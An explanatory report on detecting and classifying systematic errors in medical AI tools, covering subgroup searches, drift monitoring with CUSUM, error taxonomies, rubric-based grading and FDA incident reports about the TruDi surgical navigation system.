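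Even a tight cluster of errors can be noise, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) warn in *CB-SLICE*. They rank a cluster higher if its errors agree and its cases lie close together, and lower if it is very small. They also object that many methods use a separate language model to describe a cluster, which may name something that had no effect on the tool's decision. Their own method works with models that first predict named features, such as "asymmetry" in a skin lesion, and then base the diagnosis on them. A hospital can change one feature and see directly how much it affects the diagnosis, but only if its tool is built this way.

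### How often the searches find known faults

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) notes that real data come without a list of the true groups, which makes it hard to measure whether a search has found the right ones. *HiBug2* (2025) adds that the field has no standard way to evaluate these search methods. Researchers therefore often plant a fault in a model and check whether the search finds it.

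In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) planted three faults in chest X-ray models. For each fault, they trained and tested a model 100 times on different samples, using 1,000 films for training and 300 for testing. One in five test films belonged to the group in which the model did badly. They took the ten films most typical of a cluster and measured the share that belonged to that group, which they called "precision at 10". For comparison, they calculated the group's share of all errors without clustering.

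| Planted fault | Share of all errors | Precision at 10, images only | Best precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A collapsed-lung model that learned to link tubes and other devices with the absence of a collapse | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.64 (images and metadata) |
| An enlarged-heart model that had seen very few side views of the disease | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.91 (metadata only) |
| A model for abnormal findings, with wrong labels on 30% of the abnormal frontal films | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.74 (reports and metadata) |

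These figures make the method look better than it is. Each search could return up to five clusters, and the researchers reported the one with the highest precision. A hospital that doesn't already know the fault can't tell which cluster that is. Choosing the best of five also raises the score even when the clusters are meaningless. The best of five random sets of ten errors from the collapsed-lung model would have a precision of about 0.65 on average, slightly higher than any of the seven versions of the search achieved.

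The enlarged-heart result is more convincing, because the best of five random sets would reach only about 0.47. But the metadata recorded whether each film was a side view, so an ordinary subgroup comparison would also have found this fault. With wrong labels, only three of the seven versions did better than the plain share of errors.

The word search supported the method better than the precision figures did. Words such as "tube" and "line" consistently stood out in the reports of films that the collapsed-lung model got wrong, and a radiologist could have used them to decide what to test. For the fault with wrong labels, the word was "portable", an indirect sign of a frontal film. Results for that fault also improved when the affected group made up 30% of the test films instead of 20%. Many real subgroups are far smaller, such as the pacemaker patients in the example, who are only 2% of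 the total. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, 2025) also notes that existing benchmarks mainly use simplified misleading cues. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a tool has no systematic errors.

### Errors that fall in one direction

Subgroup tests compare the patients a tool gets wrong. Staff can also compare the wrong answers, which is useful when a tool can make several kinds of error.

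Hu, Sandhu and Wasif (2026), in *PROMPT*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on eye-test charts with 61 letter Es, each pointing up, down, left or right. With full instructions, including a rule for working out the direction, the model identified 98.6% of the letters correctly. With only the rule removed, it identified 50.1%. In 63% of its errors, its answer was "right", the way a printed E normally points. If the errors had been spread evenly over the possible directions, that share would have been between a quarter and a third.

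The average of 50.1% is also misleading because few charts had a result near it. The model read some charts almost perfectly and failed on most of the letters in others. The errors that remained with the full instructions followed another pattern. Of these 122 errors, 120 were in the smallest row, where a rule about direction can't help if the model can't see the letters clearly.

Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 16 mammogram images, each turned in four directions, and asked which way the breast was facing. Without the rule, the model made 26 errors in 64 attempts, again mostly by answering "right". The rule raised accuracy by 14.1 percentage points, just short of the researchers' 15-point target, and their planned analysis could not rule out that the rule had no effect. Because the 64 pictures came from only 16 originals, they provide much less independent evidence than 64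 separate images would. The study also tested only one model, on orientation, which is a very different task from diagnosis.

A clinic can look for the same kind of pattern by listing what each wrong note contains. If an AI note-taker makes 30 medication errors and 25 of them add a blood thinner, those 25 errors form a pattern even if the patients have nothing in common. In the experiment, restoring a rule in the instructions removed nearly all of the errors on the eye charts, so fixing this kind of pattern does not always require retraining.

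### Watching for change over time

The control chart described earlier shows sudden large changes, but it can be slow to show small, lasting ones.

Suppose the hospital sees 100 collapsed lungs a month and the tool normally misses four. The upper limit of the control chart is 4 + 3 × √(100 × 0.04 × 0.96), or 9.9, so staff investigate any month with ten or more misses. In the six months after an update, the tool misses 6, 7, 5, 8, 6 and 7. No month triggers an investigation, although the average has risen to 6.5.

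A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses from month to month:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − 5)

Here x_t is the number of misses in month t, and 5 is halfway between the normal four misses and the six that staff want to detect. The total never falls below zero, so a run of good months can't offset a later rise. For the six months above, the total is 1, 3, 3, 6, 7 and 9. If staff investigate when the total reaches 8, they start in the sixth month.

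At a steady miss rate of 6%, the control chart would take about 13 months on average to signal, and the CUSUM about eight. At the normal rate of 4%, the CUSUM would give slightly fewer false alarms, about one every 17 years instead of one every 12. Neither method can detect a fault that was already part of the normal rate, so staff still need to compare subgroups.

### Finding out why accuracy fell

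A tool's accuracy can fall because a hospital sees more of the kinds of patients the tool always did worse on, or because the tool now does worse on the same kind of patient. In the second case, the relation between the findings and the disease may have changed, for instance because a new scanner makes the rim of air look different.

Suppose that 6% of collapsed lungs were on bedside films last year, and the tool missed 20% of those and 3% of the rest. Its overall miss rate was 0.06 × 20% + 0.94 × 3%, or 4.0%. This year, 20% are on bedside films, and the tool misses 25% of those and still 3% of the rest, so its overall miss rate is 7.4%. To separate the causes, staff apply last year's miss rates to this year's patients, which gives 0.20 × 20% + 0.80 × 3%, or 6.4%. The larger share of bedside films accounts for 2.4 percentage points of the rise, and the tool's worse performance on those films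 accounts for the other 1.0.

The answer depends somewhat on the order of the calculation. If staff first apply this year's miss rates to last year's patients, the rate rises from 4.0% to 4.3%, so worse performance accounts for 0.3 points and the change in patients for the remaining 3.1. Some methods average the results over all orders, which here gives about 2.7 points for the change in patients and 0.7 for performance.

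Real patients differ in many ways at once, so staff can't make a table for every combination. Instead, they can train a second model to tell this year's patients from last year's. They then give more weight to last year's patients who resemble this year's and recalculate the tool's error rate to estimate the effect of the change in patients. The method fails if this year's patients include a type that was absent last year, because reweighting can't add missing patients. Also, if nobody recorded which films came from the portable machine, the whole rise in errors will wrongly appear to come from a change in the relation between findings and disease.

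The remedy depends on which of these has happened. If the only change is that the hospital images more patients at the bedside, the tool has an old weakness that now causes more harm, and the hospital needs a separate threshold or a human check for those films. If the tool has become worse on the same kind of film, staff should look for what changed, and the developer may need new training data.

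### Outcomes that come late, go missing or change

All of these methods need the right answer for each patient, and Liu and colleagues note that hospitals often don't collect it in routine use. Staff may have to rely on complaints and incident reports, which are voluntary and incomplete. If radiologists recheck only the films the tool flags, they will find its false alarms but not its misses.

A hospital can reduce this problem by rechecking a random sample of unflagged films, but the sample has to be large. If radiologists recheck 500 of 10,000 unflagged films and find one missed collapse, their best estimate is 20 missed collapses in all 10,000, but the exact 95% interval extends to about 110.

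If a screening tool misses a woman's cancer, the error may not be discovered for years, until she develops symptoms or attends her next screening. By then, the supplier may have replaced the model. Staff can watch for earlier signs, such as a change in the share of films the tool flags or in how often radiologists disagree with it. These signs can show that something has changed, but not whether the tool has become less accurate.

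Treatment can also change the outcome that a forecasting tool predicts. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would go to intensive care if nobody acted. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent half of these admissions. Only 20 patients now go to intensive care, so the share of correct alerts appears to fall from 40% to 20% because the tool was useful. A model retrained on these records may learn that such patients are at low risk and stop flagging them.

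To avoid this, a hospital can run a new tool for a few months and record its forecasts without showing them to anyone. It could later hide a random share of alerts, but this is hard to justify if doctors believe the alerts save lives. The X-ray tool is easier to monitor in this respect because later treatment doesn't change whether the original film showed a collapsed lung.

### What a run without errors can prove

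Sometimes staff check many cases and find no errors at all. If the true error rate is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, which is approximately:

p = 3/n

This "rule of three" means that staff need about 3,000 cases without a failure to conclude that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,750 cases. (The rule gives a one-sided limit, so it is slightly lower than the upper ends of the two-sided intervals used for the reruns.)

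The requirement applies separately to every subgroup. To show that the tool misses fewer than 1% of collapsed lungs in patients with pacemakers, the hospital would need about 300 such cases without a miss. Only 2% of its patients with a collapsed lung have a pacemaker, so it would have to wait for 15,000 collapsed lungs, which takes more than 12 years at 100 a month. If the tool had missed none of the 20 pacemaker patients in the original data, its miss rate in that group could still have been as high as 14%. For rare groups, hospitals will usually have to pool their cases or search their archives.

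For the same reason, a tool's high average accuracy doesn't show that its errors are isolated. A tool that is right for 99% of patients could still be wrong for every patient in a group that makes up 1% of the total. More generally, if the overall error rate is e, the error rate in a group that makes up a share w of the patients could be as high as e/w. Even 1,000 test cases without an error don't rule out that a tool always fails for a group that makes up 3 in 1,000 patients, because about 5% of such tests would include no one from that group.

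## How errors are classified

A hospital that reruns cases and compares subgroups will have findings about many separate errors, which it has to classify before it can count them. Most published schemes classify AI errors by what the output got wrong, which is easiest for reviewers to see but is little help in predicting whether the error will recur.

### Four things to record

A classification can show that errors recur only if it records four things separately: what went wrong, where the error originated, whether it repeats on the same input, and which patients or inputs it affects. Suppose two notes from the clinic each list a drug that nobody mentioned. In the first, the language model adds apixaban in 3 of 20 reruns, mainly when the diagnosis is atrial fibrillation. In the second, the speech recognition software transcribes a surname as a drug name, and the entry appears in every rerun.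 Both notes contain the same kind of error, but the errors differ in origin, repeatability and the inputs they affect, and they need different repairs.

Many people would call both entries hallucinations. That label describes only what went wrong, and writers disagree even about that. Patterson and colleagues use it for content that a model invents without support in the source. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for convincing but factually incorrect responses, and lists omitting a critical step as one type. A clinic that logs "12 hallucinations" in three months can't tell whether it has 12 faults or one. If staff had also logged the diagnosis, they might see that 10 of the 12 notes were about atrial fibrillation.

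The four answers need separate fields because a single list forces reviewers to choose between them. In *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (Jing, Jia and colleagues, 2025), neurologists sorted 100 wrong answers about neurology cases into perceptual failures, reasoning failures, knowledge gaps, grounding errors and visual hallucinations. This list mixes a guess about origin ("knowledge gap") with a description of an output ("visual hallucination"). If a model reports a lesion that isn't there because it never learned what a harmless variant looks like, both labels fit, but the neurologist has to choose one. The researchers classed 51% of the errors as reasoning failures and 27% as perceptual failures, and present this breakdown as a diagnosis of the root cause. The NHS medication study avoided the problem by recording the reason for each failure separately from its type.

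Each field also needs a "not tested" option. Otherwise, whoever counts the errors later will read a blank under "repeats" as a no, and will count an error that nobody tried to reproduce as isolated.

Some studies record how serious an error was or the conditions under which it occurred, as well as what went wrong. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) assessed the clinical significance of each wrong answer and, separately, whether rewording the question changed the answer. In 35 pairs of questions, one wording produced a correct answer and the other a wrong one, and 16 of those wrong answers were clinically significant. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) breaks failures down by the word substituted in the report. A single count of distorted descriptions would have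 hidden that GPT-5-mini failed in 24 of 46 cases (52%) involving "suspicious" but in only 54 of 228 (24%) involving "substantial".

### A case review borrowed from surgery

Surgeons review deaths and complications at morbidity and mortality conferences to learn from them without assigning blame. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (September 2026), Mui, Sittig and colleagues proposed a similar review for AI errors and near misses.

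A clinician starts the review by filling in 12 fields: the case title, how the event came to light, the setting, the tool, the user's role, the clinical context, the input, the output, what a safe output would have been, what was wrong, the actual or potential harm, and literature that supports the concern. An investigator can add technical details, such as the model version and settings, the origin of the source data, and whether logs exist. The review can go ahead without these details, but the reviewers record which are missing.

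They then classify the event on four axes. The trigger is the condition that exposed the weakness, and the mechanism is how the AI or the workflow around it created the risk. The clinical pathway is the effect on care, and the corrective action is the remedy.

One of the paper's illustrative cases concerns a 54-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis who is new to a primary care clinic. Her old records list 10 mg of methotrexate without saying how often she takes it. She asks for a refill of 10 mg daily, as printed on her pill bottle. Patients with her condition normally take methotrexate once a week, and daily doses can be fatal. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended refilling the daily dose with routine monitoring. The reviewers classified the case as follows:

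| Axis | Classification |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Incomplete medication history, plus a daily dose on an outside pill bottle |
| Mechanism | Deference to a wrong external source, and failure to recognise the danger of daily dosing |
| Clinical pathway | An inappropriate recommendation that could cause severe harm if the clinician accepted it |
| Corrective action | An automatic check of methotrexate frequency, pharmacist review of risky refills, monitoring of similar refills and other safeguards |

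This classification describes the error well but explains its cause less well, because "deference" restates what the model did without showing whether training, the instructions or something else led to it. The trigger suggests which patients may be at risk, but one case can't confirm this, since the model might also accept a daily dose when the records are complete.

No axis records whether the error repeats. Mui and colleagues mention earlier similar events as something an investigator may add, but their list of investigator fields doesn't include them. The omission is surprising in a framework meant to reduce recurrence. A hospital could easily correct it because the form preserves the exact prompt, which staff could run 20 times as written and 20 times without the pill bottle.

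Describing each error's mechanism in free text can also hide a pattern. In three of the other four cases, models recommended an antibiotic that interacts with the patient's warfarin, an oestrogen pill for a woman with an earlier blood clot, and no extra steroids before surgery for a woman who had taken prednisone for eight years. Each prompt stated the decisive fact, and each answer ended by ruling out any further review or adjustment. The paper describes the mechanisms as failures to recognise an interaction, a contraindication and a risk, respectively. A hospital that counted mechanisms would record three separate errors, although they could be one recurring fault. Two of the answers came from Claude Opus 4.7 and one from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the two models might share the fault.

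### Inconsistency as a type of error

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, built their classification from the failures of seven current systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5. They gave each system 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic, which doctors had chosen because each contained a feature likely to mislead a model. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the responses and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades. Only 47 of the 224 responses passed, a rate that applies to deliberately hard cases and not to everyday use. The surgeon's notes yielded 18 types of failure in five families:

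| Family | Number of types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Image analysis | 5 | The system finds one fracture, stops looking and misses another. |
| Diagnosis and management | 6 | It recommends surgery for a patient who needs conservative care. |
| Use of the history | 2 | It follows a false history instead of the image. |
| Consistency | 4 | It gives a different answer to the same case on another date. |
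| Question format | 1 | It passes a case as a multiple-choice question and fails it in free text, or the reverse. |

The first three families describe what went wrong, the fourth mostly whether answers repeat, and the fifth which inputs are affected. ClinEdge covers three of the four requirements, but it puts them on one list instead of recording each for every error. One case, a 73-year-old woman with knee pain after a fall, appears under four types: answers that change over time, conflicting answers between systems, wrong diagnosis and wrong management. The list doesn't show whether the diagnosis or the management changed. According to the accompanying text, ChatGPT had given a different diagnosis on an earlier date.

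Some of the types are also hard to tell apart without systematic reruns. Six scenarios appeared in both multiple-choice and free-text formats, giving 42 comparisons across the seven systems, and the verdict changed in 16 of them. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the effect of format is real, but each system answered each version only once, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The most convincing evidence of a format effect came from a scenario about the neck, which one system passed in multiple choice and all seven passed in free text. The researchers plan repeated runs for the next version.

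The paper also argues that the failures seem to come from shared training, because all seven systems failed the same 11 cases. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option. However, several of the wrong options were answers that systems had already given in free text, so systems were likely to choose them again. Pairs of systems agreed on 74.4% of verdicts, while 66.8% would be expected if they failed independently. The 66.8% figure matches 0.21² + 0.79², which treats every case as equally hard, so Jo and colleagues' objection to such baselines applies here too.

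*LiveMedBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, suggests the opposite, with little overlap between the 100 cases on which each model scored worst. Outsiders can't easily use ClinEdge to settle the question, because its authors have released only four cases in full. They may sell evaluations on the other 28.

### Causes inferred from a model's reasoning

To find where an error originated, reviewers often read the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) did this in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* after testing five models from 2025 on 50 difficult scans and X-rays. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%, compared with 83% for board-certified radiologists.

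The scheme has three main categories. In a perceptual error, the model misses a visible finding, reports one that isn't there, or puts it in the wrong place. In an interpretive error, it links a finding to the wrong disease or settles on a diagnosis too early. In a communication error, its final diagnosis contradicts the findings it described. Reviewers can also add one of four cognitive biases as a modifier, which lets them record a suspected cause alongside the type of error.

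The evidence for those causes is weak. GPT-5 tended to diagnose unusual chest images as acute conditions such as pneumonia. Datta and colleagues call this availability bias and suggest that such conditions are common in public training data. That is plausible, but nobody retrained the model on a different mix of images to test it. In another case, GPT-5 identified two abnormal connections between bones in the foot but named only one in its answer, probably because the prompt required a single diagnosis. Researchers could test that explanation by rerunning the case with a prompt that allows two diagnoses. Datta and colleagues describe the biases as observed tendencies whose mechanisms they have not established.

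A model's written reasoning is also part of its output. If the reasoning omits a second fracture, the model may have failed to detect the fracture, or it may have detected it but left it out of the text. These two errors would need different fixes.

The researchers ran every model three times but reported repeatability only for each model as a whole, so readers can't tell which types of error recur. They also compared scores instead of diagnoses, so two different wrong diagnoses count as agreement because both score 0.

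*LiveMedBench* infers causes from even less evidence. It gives a language model the question, the correct answer and the wrong answer, and asks for a one-sentence "root cause". Its instructions give the example of a model that recognised the disease but failed to account for the patient's pregnancy. That description makes the error more specific, but it doesn't explain why the model overlooked the pregnancy.

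Some schemes classify AI errors by causes taken from human psychology. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), reviewers used a scheme developed for doctors and found 93 errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations. The most common were stopping a search too early, settling on a diagnosis too early, and anchoring on a first idea. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cautions that doctors and models can both anchor but go wrong on different patients. A doctor may fix on a first impression, while a model may be reacting to the order of information in the prompt. A hospital has to test both on the same cases to learn whether doctors would catch a model's errors.

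### Errors that the criteria do not mention

An error can also go unclassified because nobody notices it. Many medical benchmarks score answers against a rubric, a fixed list of criteria for each question. Farrow and colleagues tested whether rubrics detect known errors. They collected answers from OpenAI's o3 model, had another model insert one error into a copy of each, and scored both versions with the benchmark's rubric. The errors came from a list of 13 types, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and advice that was not urgent enough.

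| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Same score | Copy with the error scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

The rubrics worked best when they had a criterion covering the detail that the error altered. On HealthBench, the original answer scored higher than the altered one in 73% of pairs where the inserted advice was not urgent enough, but in only 20% of pairs with a wrong dose. Yet the clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed that every wrong dose in it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Someone writing a rubric about chest pain can foresee the need to send the patient to hospital, but can't list every dose that a model might get wrong.

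Naming the error types in the rubric helped the grader catch some of them. It then caught 91% of fabricated evidence but also flagged genuine studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended. A second method searched for outside evidence on each claim. Among 380 pairs the rubric had scored equally, this method caught about 78% of the inserted errors but also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, because nobody had checked the originals for errors.

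Errors that a model inserts on request may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones. The result still matters for any count of recurring errors, because a type of error that the scoring misses will have a count near zero however often it occurs.

### The invented drug under two schemes

The false apixaban entry shows what two of these schemes would leave open:

| Question | AI Morbidity and Mortality | The 13 types in *When Rubrics Fail* |
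|---|---|---|
| What went wrong? | The note listed a drug that nobody had mentioned, and the cardiologist signed it. | No type fits exactly. |
| Where did it originate? | The mechanism would probably be "hallucinated clinical information", which names no origin. | Not recorded |
| Does it repeat? | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Which cases does it affect? | The trigger might be "atrial fibrillation, medication not discussed", a guess from one note. | Not recorded |

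The closest of the 13 types are "treatment error", a recommendation that contradicts medical evidence, and "evidence fabrication", an invented study, statistic or guideline. Apixaban is a standard drug for atrial fibrillation, so the entry contradicts the conversation but not medical knowledge. Farrow and colleagues designed their list for answers to medical questions and don't claim it is complete.

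The case review is more useful to the clinic. After it, the clinic could compare every draft with the dispensing record before the doctor signs, which would catch many invented drugs wherever they came from. But the review alone wouldn't show whether other clinics need a warning. To help determine that, staff would have to add the results of the reruns and scripted consultations described earlier, and note that the origin of the error is untested until someone changes the template or asks the supplier about the model.

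### Whether reviewers agree

Counts by category mean little if reviewers would classify the same errors differently. In the formative test of AI Morbidity and Mortality, two clinicians classified five cases on four axes and agreed on all 20 classifications. Both clinicians co-authored the paper, and the cases were illustrative vignettes with clear errors. The 20 classifications are not independent, because each case contributed four. Agreement on all five cases is compatible with a true per-case agreement rate as low as 48% (exact 95% interval). Mui and colleagues acknowledge that other reviewers and institutions still need to test the framework's reliability.

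Agreement tends to be lower on messier material. Researchers often measure it with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 75% of cases and chance would produce 25%, kappa is 0.67. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) reports the same kappa for an independent rater who re-sorted 46 disagreements between an AI system and reference answers into six categories. For severity, which had only three levels, kappa was 0.80. Raters agree more easily on broader categories, but those categories give less detail about each error.

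The raters first had to decide whether the AI had made an error. In 39 of the study's 115 disagreements, both answers were defensible, and in another 11 the reference answer was wrong. In the Finnish study, an oncologist likewise judged 15 of 78 answers correct after an automatic grader had marked them wrong.

Some types of error are harder to judge than others. Farrow and colleagues asked pairs of reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, whether an inserted error could change a patient's diagnosis or management. The pairs agreed on 69% of 117 examples. Agreement was 84% for nine types, such as wrong doses and omitted steps, but only 36% for fabricated evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses and excessive urgency. In one example, a model had attached an invented study to a correct figure about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought this would change nothing, while a doctor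 thought it might persuade a patient to consent.

If a hospital changes reviewers, an apparent rise in one of these types may therefore reflect the new reviewer's judgement. Having both reviewers classify the same sample of old cases would help check this.

### Fixed and open categories

Sorting errors into fixed categories lets researchers count them and find patterns. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) separates omissions from errors in decisions, use of evidence and assessments of the patient's status, and counts these six classes across 30 models and six phases of care. During diagnostic workup, models omitted a necessary decision in 33.4% of cases and made a wrong one in 0.3%. This imbalance suggests checking first for what a model has left out, and free-text descriptions would probably not have revealed it.

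A fixed list of error types has no category for a failure that nobody foresaw. *ClinicalMC* (2026) sorts 200 errors into four named types and "other errors", so unexpected errors are still counted. *LiveMedBench* instead has a model write a tag of two to five words for each error. These tags can describe new kinds of error, but two tags for the same error, such as "ignored pregnancy" and "missed contraindication", may be counted as different problems.

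Mui and colleagues suggest starting with open descriptions, grouping those that recur and updating the categories over time while keeping the four axes fixed. A clinic could do the same with the four requirements. When an invented drug first appears in a draft, staff might file the error under "other", with a plain description and the saved draft. After the fourth or fifth case, they could create a category called "drug not mentioned in the consultation". They would then have to reclassify the older cases, or the error would appear to have started when they created the category.

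## What incident reports can and cannot show

Incident reports from many hospitals can reveal a fault that no single hospital would notice. A sudden rise in reports about one product may therefore be evidence of a systemic cause, but it can also have several other explanations. The TruDi Navigation System, a surgical tool, is a recent example of such a rise.

### From eight reports to at least 100

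TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. It had been on the market for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the software. In February 2026, Reuters reported that the FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports about the device before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury, and at least 100 since.

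According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a surgeon was using TruDi in an operation where something went wrong. It said no credible evidence connects the system or its AI with the injuries.

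Reports rose roughly ninefold, from 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in about four years). The risk to each patient may have risen by much less, or not at all. Suppose surgeons used TruDi in 2,000 operations a year before the change and 20,000 a year after it. The rate would then have been 1.3 reports per 1,000 operations before and 1.25 after. If they had continued to use it in 2,000 operations a year, the later rate would be 12.5 per 1,000. The FDA's reports do not include the number of operations, so they can't show which case is closer to the truth.

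The injuries alone are easier to explain by growth in use. If use, reporting and risk had all stayed the same, the chance of at most one of the 11 injuries falling in the first three of the seven years would be about 2%. If surgeons had used the system twice as often after the change, the chance would be about 15%.

Greater use is one of at least four possible explanations, and more than one may be true:

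| Explanation | What one would expect to find | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in the new software | More position errors per operation with the new version than with the old one | Saved operations, replayed on both versions |
| More use | The same number of events per operation as before | The number of operations carried out with each version |
| More reporting | More reports about similar products without AI as well | Hospital records of faults that nobody reported to the FDA |
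| Complications unrelated to the tool | Injuries in operations where the system showed the correct position | Logs of the displayed position, compared with scans taken after the injury |

If staff had merely become more willing to report small faults, injuries should make up a smaller share of the later reports. One of the eight reports before the change involved an injury, compared with about one in ten after it. With only eight earlier reports, the true share before the change could be anywhere from under 1% to 53% (exact 95% interval), so this comparison can't rule out increased reporting.

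Replaying saved operations would test the software most directly. Investigators would need the patient's scan, the signals from the tracked instruments and copies of both software versions. If the new version places the tip of an instrument 5 mm from where the old version places it, and a scan taken after the injury agrees with the old version, the new software is very probably at fault. If both versions show the same wrong position, the cause is more likely to be the tracking equipment, the way staff set it up, or code that the two versions share. If nobody saved the signals, investigators can't run this test.

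Even a fault in the new software may not come from machine learning. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Reuters, Acclarent described software that identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points chosen by the surgeon. Most of the alleged errors concerned the position of the instruments, which also depends on tracking. *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*, an Asharq Al-Awsat article in Arabic on medical AI in court, lists the AI functions, the tracking, and the set-up and use of the system as possible causes. An update could have introduced a tracking fault even if the trained model worked as intended.

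### The lawsuits over TruDi

Two women who had strokes after sinus operations, Erin Ralph in 2022 and Donna Fernihough in 2023, have sued Acclarent and other defendants in Texas. Lawsuits can force a company to release test results and design documents that incident reports lack, but this takes time. Before suing, Ralph asked to question Acclarent under oath to investigate a possible product liability claim. A trial court agreed, but in June 2024 the Texas Court of Appeals directed it to deny her request (*In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, 2024). She had not shown why the questioning was necessary, according to HarrisMartin's *Texas Appeals Court Denies Petition for Pre-Suit Deposition in Device Case*.

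Tangermann reports in *AI-Powered Surgery Tool Repeatedly Injuring Patients, Lawsuits Claim* that Fernihough's suit alleges Acclarent lowered its safety standards and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Even if this is true, the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the company measured. If the goal was for the software to label 80% of anatomical structures correctly, the figure doesn't show how often the system displays an instrument in the wrong place.

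Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Both cases were still open in February 2026. On 21 September 2026, Texas's Fifth Court of Appeals rejected Acclarent's petition about redacted parts of documents in a lawsuit, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The ruling concerned access to the documents and did not decide whether the technology had injured anyone.

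A verdict in either case would leave much of the question unanswered. The suits name the same surgeon in both operations, so the cases may share his technique or equipment set-up as well as the device. Investigators would need data from other hospitals to learn whether other surgeons' patients face the same risk.

### How reports reach the FDA

US rules require manufacturers and importers of medical devices, and the facilities that use them, to report certain events to the FDA, which keeps the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers have to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. They usually have 30 days, or five if the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. A report does not have to establish that the device caused the event.

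Manufacturers need to report a malfunction only when a repeat would probably kill or seriously injure someone. They can comply with this rule without finding out how likely a repeat is or which patients it would affect.

Babic and colleagues explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that some systematic errors do not fit this scheme. If a tool gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and she turns out not to have it, her case is not evidence of a malfunction, because even a perfectly calibrated tool will be wrong about one in five such patients. But if 100 patients get a score of 80% and only 30 have the disease, the tool is clearly faulty. Even ten patients could show this, because if the scores were right, fewer than one in 1,000 groups of ten would include three or fewer patients with the disease. A report about any one of these patients would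 not reveal the fault.

Babic and colleagues matched 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a list of 823 AI devices. Important details were often missing, and more often than in reports on medical devices in general:

| Missing information | AI devices | Medical devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
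| When the event happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

(The paper's own counts for the second row, 610 of 943 reports, give 65% instead of 73%.)

When incident reports omit the location, a reader can't tell whether ten reports describe the same fault at ten hospitals or a badly configured tool at one. When they omit the date, nobody can check whether the errors began with a software update. Manufacturers can't always supply the missing details. For example, the maker of the Dario blood glucose monitor wrote in one report that the user had refused to troubleshoot the problem with its staff.

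The categories can also mislead. Only two of the 943 reports recorded a death. Both people had used the Dario monitor, and both reports indicated that the death was unrelated to the device. Another report recorded an injury after a heart-scan analysis wrongly found nothing abnormal. The manufacturer later traced the result to an analyst's mistake, not to the software. That mistake could still recur if other analysts had received the same poor training, but a reader couldn't tell this from the category "injury".

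Researchers can find such problems by reading the written descriptions, but Babic and colleagues consider this impractical on a large scale without purpose-built text-analysis software. The FDA may also have little staff time for this work. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency was struggling to keep up with applications for AI devices after losing key staff. A government spokesperson said the health department was looking to increase its capacity.

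Two products, a system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and the Dario monitor (275), account for 63% of the total. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of reports, but according to their breakdown by product type, no four devices could account for more than 82%. They caution that these products may not be unusually unsafe, because their manufacturers may report more diligently.

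### What recalls add

A recall is usually better evidence of a systemic fault than a single report, because manufacturers normally recall a product for a defect they expect to affect more than one patient or machine. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin and colleagues looked for recalls and adverse event reports on 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023. They found 489 adverse events, including 30 injuries and one death, but these involved only 36 devices (5.2%). Manufacturers had recalled 40 devices, some repeatedly, for a total of 113 recalls.

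Of the 36 devices with reported events, 14 (38.9%) were recalled, compared with 26 of the other 655 (4.0%). The reports may have led to some of these recalls. But widely used devices also have more chances to produce a report and to reveal a defect, which could explain part of the association.

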